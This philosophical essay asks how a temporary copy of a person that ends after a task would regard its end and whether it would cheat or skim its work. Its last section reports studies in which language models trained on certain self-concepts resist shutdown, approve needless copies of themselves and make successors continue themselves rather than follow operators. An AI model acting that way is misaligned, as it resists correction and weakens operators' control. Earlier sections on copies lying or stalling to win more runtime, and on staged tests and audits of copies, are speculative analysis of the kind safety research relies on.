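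Parfit admitted that this was one of the cases where his view was hardest to believe. Before the scan, the man on Earth could look forward to forty years on Mars. Afterwards, he would have to direct his concern back to the moment of the scan and then forward along the replica's life. A copy might therefore agree with Parfit in theory and still dread what happens at five o'clock.

*Fission, sameness, and survival* points out that the relation Parfit cares about also holds between branches, so two sibling copies already survive in each other while both are running. If that sounds wrong, the relation may not capture what people ordinarily mean by survival.

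### The view that the dying man loses everything

Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, conceded that most people would think the dying man's prospects were nearly as bad as ordinary death. The replica feels nothing when the man pinches himself. When the man's heart fails, he will die, although someone exactly like him will go on living. On this view, the copy loses its whole future at five o'clock, and Hugh's long life is at best a consolation.

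The philosopher Bernard Williams supported this view with a case that Parfit retells. A man will be awake and in pain while a surgeon erases his memories and then gives him Napoleon's memories and character. None of this gives the man reason to expect that the pain will stop being his. So it seems that a future can be his without any psychological links to the present. If so, the copy's links to Hugh may not be enough to make Hugh's future its own.

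Parfit replied with a series of cases. If surgeons replaced 1 percent of a man's cells with exact duplicates, he would clearly survive. If they replaced all his cells, most people would say that the result was someone else. But if survival is all-or-nothing, then at some point between the two, replacing a few more cells must kill him, although the person who wakes up would be exactly alike either way. Parfit thought it more plausible that the question of whether the man survives has no real answer in such cases. He compared it to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with the same name and rules. Someone who knows those facts has nothing more to find out about whether it is the same club.

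He also saw that if having a replica is as good as ordinary survival, as he had concluded, then ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replaced by a replica. A copy that accepted this might dread its end less, because it would think ordinary survival is worth less than people suppose.

Cleeveley (2024) argues that both sides are partly right because "I" can refer to either a person in John Locke's sense, who would survive the teleporter, or a human animal, which would not. A copy running on a computer has no animal body, so only the first sense could connect it with Hugh.

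People who volunteer for scanning may be especially likely to think survival is all-or-nothing. Weir argues in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* that the usual reason for wanting to become a nonbiological "posthuman" makes sense only if the intuitive view of identity is correct. Copies of someone who agreed to a scan in the hope of living on could therefore see their own end as death.

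### A future self for the length of a task

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks that people have practical reasons to identify with their future selves, whatever the metaphysical facts are. Her paper *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) starts with the question of what makes someone one person at a single moment. A woman may be reading, tapping her foot and feeling thirsty all at once. Korsgaard argues that she is still one person because she has to act and has only one body to act with. If the two halves of her brain sent conflicting signals to her limbs, neither half would achieve anything.

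Choosing also requires a point of view. When the woman decides whether to keep reading or fetch a drink, she thinks of herself as someone who has both desires and can decide between them for reasons, rather than just waiting to see which is stronger.

Korsgaard then extends this unity over time. Even a trivial action "takes you some way into the future", because someone has to carry it out. She concludes that the idea of a merely present self has no clear content for a person who acts. She holds that someone is one person because they have one life to lead, which reverses the usual view.

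The argument applies even to a copy with only hours left. If the copy starts reading a 200-page inspection record at ten, it relies on the later reader who will reach the last page at four. If it didn't care about that reader, it would have no reason to take notes or even to start. It therefore has a future self until it finishes its report.

Anomaly objects that this argument shows much less than Korsgaard wants. A rewarding project may take a few weeks and a friendship may last a few months, so pursuing them requires a self that lasts only that long. This is a good objection to the claim that a person is one agent from youth to old age, but it barely weakens the argument when applied to the copy, whose task takes up its whole separate existence. As the task nears its end, though, Korsgaard's argument supports a shorter and shorter future self, which at one minute to five lasts only one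 minute.

A copy's future self could last longer if the copy were part of a larger agent. Korsgaard allows that two people who communicate can become one agent for a particular activity, and that citizens form a state by adopting a way to settle conflicts and plan together. Hugh and his copies could perhaps do the same. A copy's future self might then be the successor who reads its notes tomorrow and finishes the work. However, Korsgaard's argument only gives a copy reason to identify with whoever completes its plans, not to regard Hugh's toothache next year as its own.

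### Hanson's temporary workers

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) tries to predict how copies would live if they were common. He expects that most emulated people, or "ems", would be temporary copies that end after a short task. He calls a copy a "spur" if an em creates it at the start of a workday and retires or ends it by the close. Spurs would do most of the work, and many of their tasks would take about an hour of subjective time. They would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but nobody would keep what they learned on the job.

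Hanson expects ems to see a spur as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, much as Parfit viewed his lost half hour, and not to think of its end as death. That attitude is easiest for the em who makes the spur and will still exist that evening. The spur is in the position of Parfit's dying man. It remembers accepting the arrangement that morning, but it may feel differently once it knows it is the spur.

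Hanson's ems would also have advantages that a copy of Hugh would lack. All the copies of one human would form a "clan", and he expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. People who dreaded ending would presumably make poor spurs and be copied less often. Ems would trust their clans more than people now trust their families, and the members of a clan would share finances and legal liability. A spur might therefore see its clan's future as partly its own. An early copy of Hugh would have little or no clan, and no custom from which to take reassurance.

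Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived. AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, which makes his em economy much less likely. His prediction about how spurs would regard their end could still be right, because it depends on the habits of people used to copying themselves rather than on what other machines can do.

### Karnofsky's constant replacement

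Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, answers "Sort of" in his *Digital People FAQ* when he asks whether a digital copy of him would be him. He writes in *What counts as death?* that in an important sense he stops existing at every moment and a new person replaces him. He cares about these later people for the same sorts of reasons he cares about friends and loved ones, because they share his personality and continue his projects and relationships. If someone made many copies of him, he thinks he would be all of them in one sense and none of them in another.

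Karnofsky says he would mind dying mainly because it would end those projects and relationships. If Hugh's copy thinks the same way, it has little to fear at five o'clock, because Hugh will continue nearly everything it cares about. It would lose only the few hours of its own life and whatever it failed to write down.

Karnofsky presents this as how things feel to him rather than as a proof. He suggests that doubters try believing it for a week and predicts that they would soon act normally. What the Tibetan monastics reported is a reason for caution, since they strongly feared the self's destruction despite believing that no self lasts.

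The *FAQ* also describes temporary copies that run fast while they work and then retire at slow speed. Hanson expects this retirement to cost very little. A copy that could look forward to it would have a future self in the ordinary sense, so people who run copies could avoid much of the problem by retiring them instead of ending them.

### How ordinary people judge duplicates

Many philosophers assume that people's ordinary idea of a person rules out being in two places at once. Weaver and Turri, in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, tested this in six online experiments with 656 US residents. In the first, a man named Derek activates a teleporter on Earth. One figure steps out on Venus and hugs Derek's wife. Another steps out on Mars and hugs his mother. No figure remains on Earth. Of the 50 people who read this story, 70 percent said that Derek hugged both women. In a comparison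 story with only one figure, 86 percent said that Derek hugged his wife and someone else hugged his mother.

The other experiments changed the details, for example by giving each half of Derek's brain a new body or by having the two figures collect a shirt from Venus and pants from Mars.

| Duplication story | People who read it | Said Derek did both things | Placed Derek in both locations |
|---|---|---|---|
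| Hugs on Venus and Mars | 50 | 70% | 56% |
| Half of his brain in each of two bodies | 51 | 73% | 51% |
| Collecting clothes or children | 101 | 78% | 81% |
| Staying for a second, an hour or a week | 154 | 80% | 77% |
| Gaining or losing weight while away | 100 | 77% | 88% |
| Short version with exact times | 48 | 70% | 79% |

If both figures are Derek, they must also be the same person as each other, and most participants accepted this too. In the fifth experiment, each figure spent a week away. In one version, one figure gained five pounds and the other lost five. Across both versions, 78 percent of participants agreed at least somewhat that the same person had collected the shirt and the pants.

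The results in the last column are hard to compare across experiments because the first two asked where Derek was at the end of the story, while the others asked whether he had been in each place at any point. The second question makes it easier to name both places. In the final experiment, 19 percent of the people who read about only one traveler still said he had been on both planets.

These answers make it more plausible that a copy of an ordinary person would accept Hugh or a sibling as itself. But participants were judging Derek from the outside, and neither figure was about to stop existing while the other lived on. Participants also didn't say whether the figure on Venus should worry about what happens to the one on Mars. A person can call both figures Derek without believing that either has a personal reason to care about the other's future.

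Some participants may have meant only that each figure was *a* Derek, just as two theaters can put on the same opera. Parfit discusses this idea, which he takes from Williams, using the example of fifty replicas of Greta Garbo at 30, each an instance, or token, of one type of person. If a copy thought of itself as the type, its own end would hardly matter while other instances were running. Parfit doubted that anyone could think of themselves this way, because a type is abstract, like a number.

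### What a copy would count as its own

A copy can care about the future even if it doesn't expect to have a future of its own. Parfit distinguishes direct concern for oneself, such as fear of pain, from concern that comes from caring about other things. Hugh's copy would start with his love for his children and his wish for a safe bridge, and it could keep both whatever it believed about identity.

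Guilt is different because it depends on memory. If the copy skips half the records and hides this, Hugh may suffer from the bad advice, but he won't feel guilty about a shortcut he doesn't know about. Only a successor with the copy's memories would. Most people probably wouldn't blame Hugh either. In another of Parfit's stories, a judge convicts a replica of a crime the original committed before the replica existed, and Parfit expects most readers to side with the replica.

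The table shows what the copy would regard as happening to itself or to someone it treats as its future self. It leaves out concern for other people and for the bridge.

| View of identity | Who counts as the copy's future self | Future costs and benefits it would count as its own |
|---|---|---|
| Survival is all-or-nothing and stops with this copy | The same copy until five o'clock | Boredom, guilt or satisfaction before it ends, and nothing afterwards |
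| Connectedness or continuity is what matters, whatever the cause | The same copy, Hugh, siblings, later copies and successors, to the extent that each is connected to it | Most of what happens to Hugh if the scan is recent, including harm from bad advice, but less if the scan is old |
| Acting requires a self that will finish the act | The same copy until the task is done, and perhaps others who share its plan | Success or failure at the task, and any extra work that a careless start causes later |
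| A spur is a part that an em chooses not to remember | The em that made it and, more loosely, the clan | The clan's income, legal liability and reputation |
| A new person replaces the old one at every moment | Strictly nobody, but in a looser sense every later version of Hugh | The fate of Hugh's projects and relationships, which it would care about as people care about those they love |
| One person can be in several places | The same copy, its siblings and probably Hugh | Whatever happens to any of them, provided that calling someone the same person also brings concern for that person's future |

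## How would a copy that ends after its task behave?

Hugh's copy has 200 pages of inspection records to read by five o'clock. It could read half, guess at the rest and report "about fifteen years" as if it had read them all. If Hugh is honest mainly because he has to live with what he does, his copy, which ends after the task, has lost much of its reason to keep reading. But it may still read every page if he is honest for other reasons.

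### A simple model of cheating

Suppose a person cheats whenever the present gain is greater than everything that counts against it:

g > cL + m + ah

Here g is the gain from cheating now, and L is the later harm to the cheater, such as guilt. The weight c, from 0 to 1, measures how connected the cheater is to their future self. The term m is the immediate discomfort of cheating, h is the harm to other people, and a is how much the cheater cares about those people. The formula is only an illustration, and the numbers below do not come from data.

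Suppose a person has g = 3, L = 4, m = 1, h = 4 and a = 0.4. If c is 0.7, the right side is 2.8 + 1 + 1.6 = 5.4, so the person stays honest. If c is 0, the right side is 2.6, so the person cheats. If concern for others rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the right side becomes 3.4 and the person is honest again, even without any tie to the future self. A person with little to gain would also stay honest at c = 0. For example, a copy with nothing to spend money on might value a bribe at only 0.5, well below 2.6.

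With these numbers, losing the future self changes the person's behavior only if the gain is between 2.6 and 5.4. The person resists smaller gains and gives in to larger ones with or without a future self. Whether a copy is less honest than its original therefore depends on how much it stands to gain as well as on how it sees its future.

The term cL can shrink in two ways. A copy may feel no tie to any later self, which makes c zero, or it may still feel that tie but have little time left to feel guilty, which makes L small. The second seems more likely for a copy that runs for only a day. Suppose the copy ends at five in the afternoon and c is close to 1. If it cheats at ten in the morning, it has seven hours to feel guilty. If that guilt amounts to 1, the right side is about 3.6 and the copy stays honest. At ten to five, there is hardly any time for guilt, so the right side falls back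 to about 2.6 and the copy cheats. On these assumptions, reviewers should start with the work a copy does just before it ends.

### What could tempt a copy

A copy that ends after its task escapes the later consequences of lying, but it also loses some of the reasons to lie. Psychologists usually tempt people with a few dollars, but money is unlikely to tempt a copy, which could at most leave it to Hugh. Many other human reasons for lying also depend on having a future. An employee may hide a mistake to keep his job, but a copy that ends at five has no job to keep, so it might find it easier than Hugh would to write "I skipped pages 90 to 140".

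Relief from tedious work is a more likely temptation, but its strength depends on what ends the copy. If the copy will run until five o'clock whatever it does, skipping pages gives it free time. It could use that time to think about its family or write to Hugh, and it may value its last two hours more than Hugh values an ordinary afternoon. If the copy ends as soon as it hands in its report, skipping pages only brings the end closer. A copy that dreads its end would have a reason to work slowly or to claim that the job needs another day.

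The chance to live longer could be the largest temptation for a copy that ends after its task. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes saving an emulated person at a moment of peak alertness, starting a new copy from that state for each short job, and deleting the copy afterwards. He estimates that this could multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than about an hour, but adds that emulated people who care mainly about themselves "would prefer to escape".

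Feeling close to the future self could make this kind of dishonesty worse. Suppose a lie would win the copy another year of running, worth 10 to the self who lives through it. Like any future benefit, that value is multiplied by c. The other numbers stay the same because the copy would now be around to feel the guilt. At a c of 0.9, the gain is 9 and the right side is 6.2, so the copy lies, but at a c of 0.2, the gain is 2 and the right side is 3.4, so it tells the truth. This reversal couldn't appear in the studies of cheating for small sums, because nobody in them could gain a longer life by cheating.

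Whoever runs the copies could remove this temptation by fixing the ending time in advance and ignoring requests for more time. That brings back the temptation to save effort, but a copy that skims a report is a smaller problem than one that is trying to stay alive.

### What the three views predict

| View | Lying | Effort | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| People behave well largely for the sake of their future selves | More lies, if the gain is moderate and the harm is hard to see | Less care with dull work, especially near the end | Rewards that reach the copy after its end count for nothing, and rewards to Hugh count if it sees him as itself |
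| A weaker tie to the future self makes people more generous | Fewer lies if the copy cares more about others, but otherwise no protection | More effort for others, on the same condition | The copy readily gives up rewards it would not be there to enjoy |
| Beliefs about the future self hardly matter | About as many lies as Hugh would tell | About as much care as Hugh would take | The copy waits as Hugh would, except for rewards it can't receive |

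On the first view, the copy may cheat only if m + ah is small, so its behavior depends on how much harm it expects. An unsafe bridge could kill people. If h is 20, the right side is 9 even at c = 0, and the copy reads every page. But it may think there is only a 1 in 20 chance that the pages it skips contain anything important. The expected harm is then 1, the right side falls to 1.4, and a gain of 3 would make it skim. Hugh himself, with 2.8 more on the right side, would still read every page.

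This could be a particular weakness of HCH, which splits a large question into many small ones. The copy that adds up the builders' estimates may not know that anyone is thinking of building a bridge. Telling each copy what its answer is for would take a little extra time but give a conscientious copy a reason to be careful.

The second view gives less reason to expect honesty from a copy than it first appears to. Parfit reported caring more about other people after he changed his mind about the self. In the formula, a copy that reacted as he did would stay honest at c = 0 if its concern for others, a, rose above 0.5. But there was little sign of such a rise in the charity experiments, where people who felt disconnected from their future selves gave away no more of next week's money than others did. A copy also has only a few hours left to give to others, and it can use those itself.

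If the third view is right, m and ah account for most of Hugh's honesty. Suppose L is 0.5 and m is 3, while the other numbers stay the same. The right side is then 4.95 for Hugh (c = 0.7) and 4.6 for the copy (c = 0), so the copy resists a gain of 3 just as Hugh does. It would also share his faults, so if Hugh skims dull reports on Friday afternoons, the copy will too.

A copy that runs for a day would probably keep Hugh's m, even if m itself depends on having a future. A boy may come to feel uncomfortable about lying because his parents punish him for it, and the discomfort might fade in a man who could never be caught again. But habits of that kind usually take time to fade, and the copy would have only hours to lose habits Hugh has built up over forty years.

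The three views differ least about patience. Nobody waits for a payment that will come after their death, unless someone else will benefit. But Hugh will be there to receive either $80 today or $100 next month, so a copy that cares about Hugh as he cares about himself should choose as he would. During the task, the copy should be about as patient as usual, because connectedness hardly weakens in a few hours.

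### Why a straight line is a poor guide

A speculative forecast for the copy would extend the correlation between closeness and cheating to a person with no future self. In the national survey, a connectedness rating of zero was about 2.1 standard deviations below average. If the correlation of -0.33 from the anagram task held in that population, people who rated themselves at zero would score about 0.7 standard deviations above average on cheating.

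People who report no connection to their future self still expect to have one. They expect someone to wake up in their bed next week, spend their money and remember what they did. A copy that ends after its task will have no such person to feel connected to. The Tibetan monastics gave ratings close to zero, yet most said they would keep six more months of life for themselves. The correlation also may not be causal, in which case it can't be used to predict the copy's behavior.

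Even if the correlation is causal, the effect may not be linear. In the first example, where the gain is 3, the person cheats only if c is below 0.1. In a study of people with c between 0.3 and 0.9, nobody would cheat, and extending a straight line through the results to c = 0 would wrongly predict an honest copy. If the gain were 5, everyone with c below 0.6 would cheat. The study would find a strong relation between c and cheating, and the line would predict even more cheating at zero. But a person with c at 0.3 would already be cheating, so lowering c to zero would change nothing.

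The line also assumes that nothing else changes. But a man who learns that he is a copy with eight hours left may resent Hugh, which would lower a, or he may feel that the bridge is the last good thing he can do. The human evidence is mixed. One teenager in Atlanta concluded that because everyone dies, he need not care about other people, while some parents in Malawi who had expected to die early were paying for school uniforms. Unlike the copy, none of them knew exactly when they would die.

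### Choosing whom to copy

The average person's behavior matters less if someone chooses whom to copy. Suppose only one person in a hundred would work carefully without a future self. A scheme that copies people at random would fail, but a scheme that copies a single person would only need to find one who works that way.

The economist Bryan Caplan's criticism of Hanson's forecast centers on which people would be copied. Hanson reasons that emulated people would behave much as humans do, but also expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. In a 2016 review on Econlib, Caplan asked why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. He expected heavy selection for docility, and in a second Econlib post he wrote that the entire analysis "hinges on which people get emulated". A month later, Caplan (2016) restated his prediction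 that most emulated people would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". One of his reasons was that most humans would not regard emulated people as human, so their laws would not treat them as human either.

In his reply, *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson concedes that emulated people might be somewhat more submissive than today's workers, but he notes that working habits have varied widely before. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and people today still understand those men by analogy with themselves. He thinks the best comparison is with the few hundred most productive people alive today, who are not motivated by threats of pain. Threats seem useful mainly for routine physical labor, and much less for work that requires initiative or careful thought.

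Caplan is right that selection undermines any forecast based on typical people. The students and online volunteers in the cheating studies are a poor guide to a person picked from millions. But docility is a doubtful trait to select for if the aim is honest advice. A docile copy that senses the town wants a cheap repair may say the old bridge will last another twenty years. It would feel uncomfortable about disobeying an instruction, but perhaps not about pleasing the person who gave it. HCH is supposed to deliver Hugh's judgment, which includes telling people when they have asked the wrong question.

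Shulman expects the best candidates to combine productivity with suitable values and views about identity. He gives examples of quite different people who could accept deletion. A soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times, provided other copies could take up her projects. Someone with Parfit's view might think that being deleted and replaced by a copy made the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of a party. The soldier's honesty would depend on a high value of a, while the second person's would depend on counting other copies as future selves.

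Choosing people by what they say about identity would be risky. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives teletransportation. Some of them might feel differently if they learned that they were the copy due for deletion, much as the monastics reported fearing the destruction of a self they did not believe in.

### Testing and checking copies

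Emulation would allow direct tests that are impossible with living people. Shulman suggests putting copies through staged situations and observing their software to learn where their loyalties lie. An experimenter could hide a report of a serious crack on page 150 of the inspection records and give the records to a thousand copies of Hugh. Half would be told that they will end at five, and half that they will go on running. If the first group missed the crack more often, or more often claimed to have read pages they had skipped, this would show that expecting to end made the copies less patient or less honest.

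The results should carry over well to real work, because the copies that do the work can start from the same saved state as the copies in the test. Shulman adds that ending copies after a limited time would keep their values from drifting. One weakness is that a copy may suspect a test and behave better than it otherwise would. A more serious objection is that the test would end many minds that might be as conscious as Hugh's, only to learn how they react when told they will end.

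A copy that can never rule out a test also has a reason to behave, but only if it would learn the result before it ends. Suppose one copy in ten is audited while it is still running, and failing is as bad for it as a loss of 5. This adds an expected loss of 0.5, raising the right side from 2.6 to 3.1, just enough to outweigh a gain of 3. An audit the next morning, after the copy has ended, would add nothing for a copy that cares only about itself.

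In *The state of the steering problem*, Christiano thought he had a reasonable candidate for a useful and safe system, given a machine that answers any precise question as well as a human could. But he wrote that the proposal was hard to test and "relies on the sensible behavior of humans in very exotic situations". Waking up as a temporary copy would surely be one of those situations. His list of open problems does not mention how such a person would feel about ending, or whether they would keep trying.

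The worry applies less to the AI systems that Christiano hoped to build in practice. Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, tells readers to picture a "corrigible" assistant rather than HCH with humans in the boxes. Such an assistant is extremely cautious about whether it is really helping and wants its operators to correct it. Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable account of his views. Zhu also describes random audits with harsh punishments as part of training such an assistant. These audits can change how later versions behave, even if the version that failed no longer exists.

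### Language models with different selves

Today's AI assistants are language models, and developers can start and end thousands of running copies of one. No published study appears to have tested whether a copy lies more or works less carefully when it learns that it will end. The closest evidence is on how models' statements about being ended vary with what they take themselves to be.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five openly available models on different accounts of what "I" refers to: the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), the process now running, the family of related models, the model's goal, or its preferences. Each account included rules about when that self ends. The "process" version, for example, learned that it ends when its process does, even if someone saves the conversation and replays it. Hao and Ho trained each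 version on 1,200 short questions and answers, after removing any mention of desires, intentions or value judgments.

The models then chose between options in written scenarios. When a maintainer proposed to end the process and let a new one take over the work, the "process" versions refused 52 percentage points more often than the untrained models. The "weights" versions refused deletion of their weights 45 points more often. Most versions became more willing to lose the things they did not identify with, so the training did not make the models resist change in general.

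In another scenario, the maintainer would shut the model down and give its work to a substitute that could do it equally well. The table shows how often the models accepted this and how often they said that an identical model running elsewhere was them, averaged over the five models.

| What "I" refers to | Said an identical model was itself | Accepted an identical substitute | Accepted an unrelated substitute |
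|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

If a copy thinks its survival stops with its own process, it objects to ending even if a perfect substitute carries on. A copy that sees the substitute as itself mostly doesn't mind. One would expect the same from philosophers who held these views.

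Models whose self could exist in many places tended to accept their own end, but they also approved making a needless extra copy of themselves 42 to 53 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the untrained models. When they could configure a more capable successor, the "family", "goal" and "preferences" versions made it a continuation of themselves 43 to 48 percent of the time. The untrained models did so 4 percent of the time and otherwise had the successor follow the operator. If human copies reacted in the same way, a copy of Hugh who regarded all the copies as himself might end calmly at five but go easy on another copy's mistakes when asked to check its work.

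All of these results are stated choices, from one training run for each version. Hao and Ho did not give the models a chance to lie, slack off or prevent a real shutdown. The models may also have been repeating a pattern from human writing, which has many characters who resist their own end. A model that has learned "I end when this process ends" may pick the answer such a character would give.

A language model's effort may not respond to rewards as a person's does. *Artificial Effort* (2026) gave language models tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work. Neither promising the models money nor telling them to act like human participants had a detectable effect on their accuracy. Hugh's copy would find page 150 tedious because Hugh would, so a language model reading page 150 as carefully as page 1 is not evidence that the copy would do the same.

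Models also change their idea of themselves far more easily than people do. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that merely assigning a model an identity shifted its associations and behavior, and the shift did not look like simple role-playing. A few sentences in the morning's instructions saying that it will live on in Hugh would probably affect Hugh's copy less than similar sentences would affect a language model.
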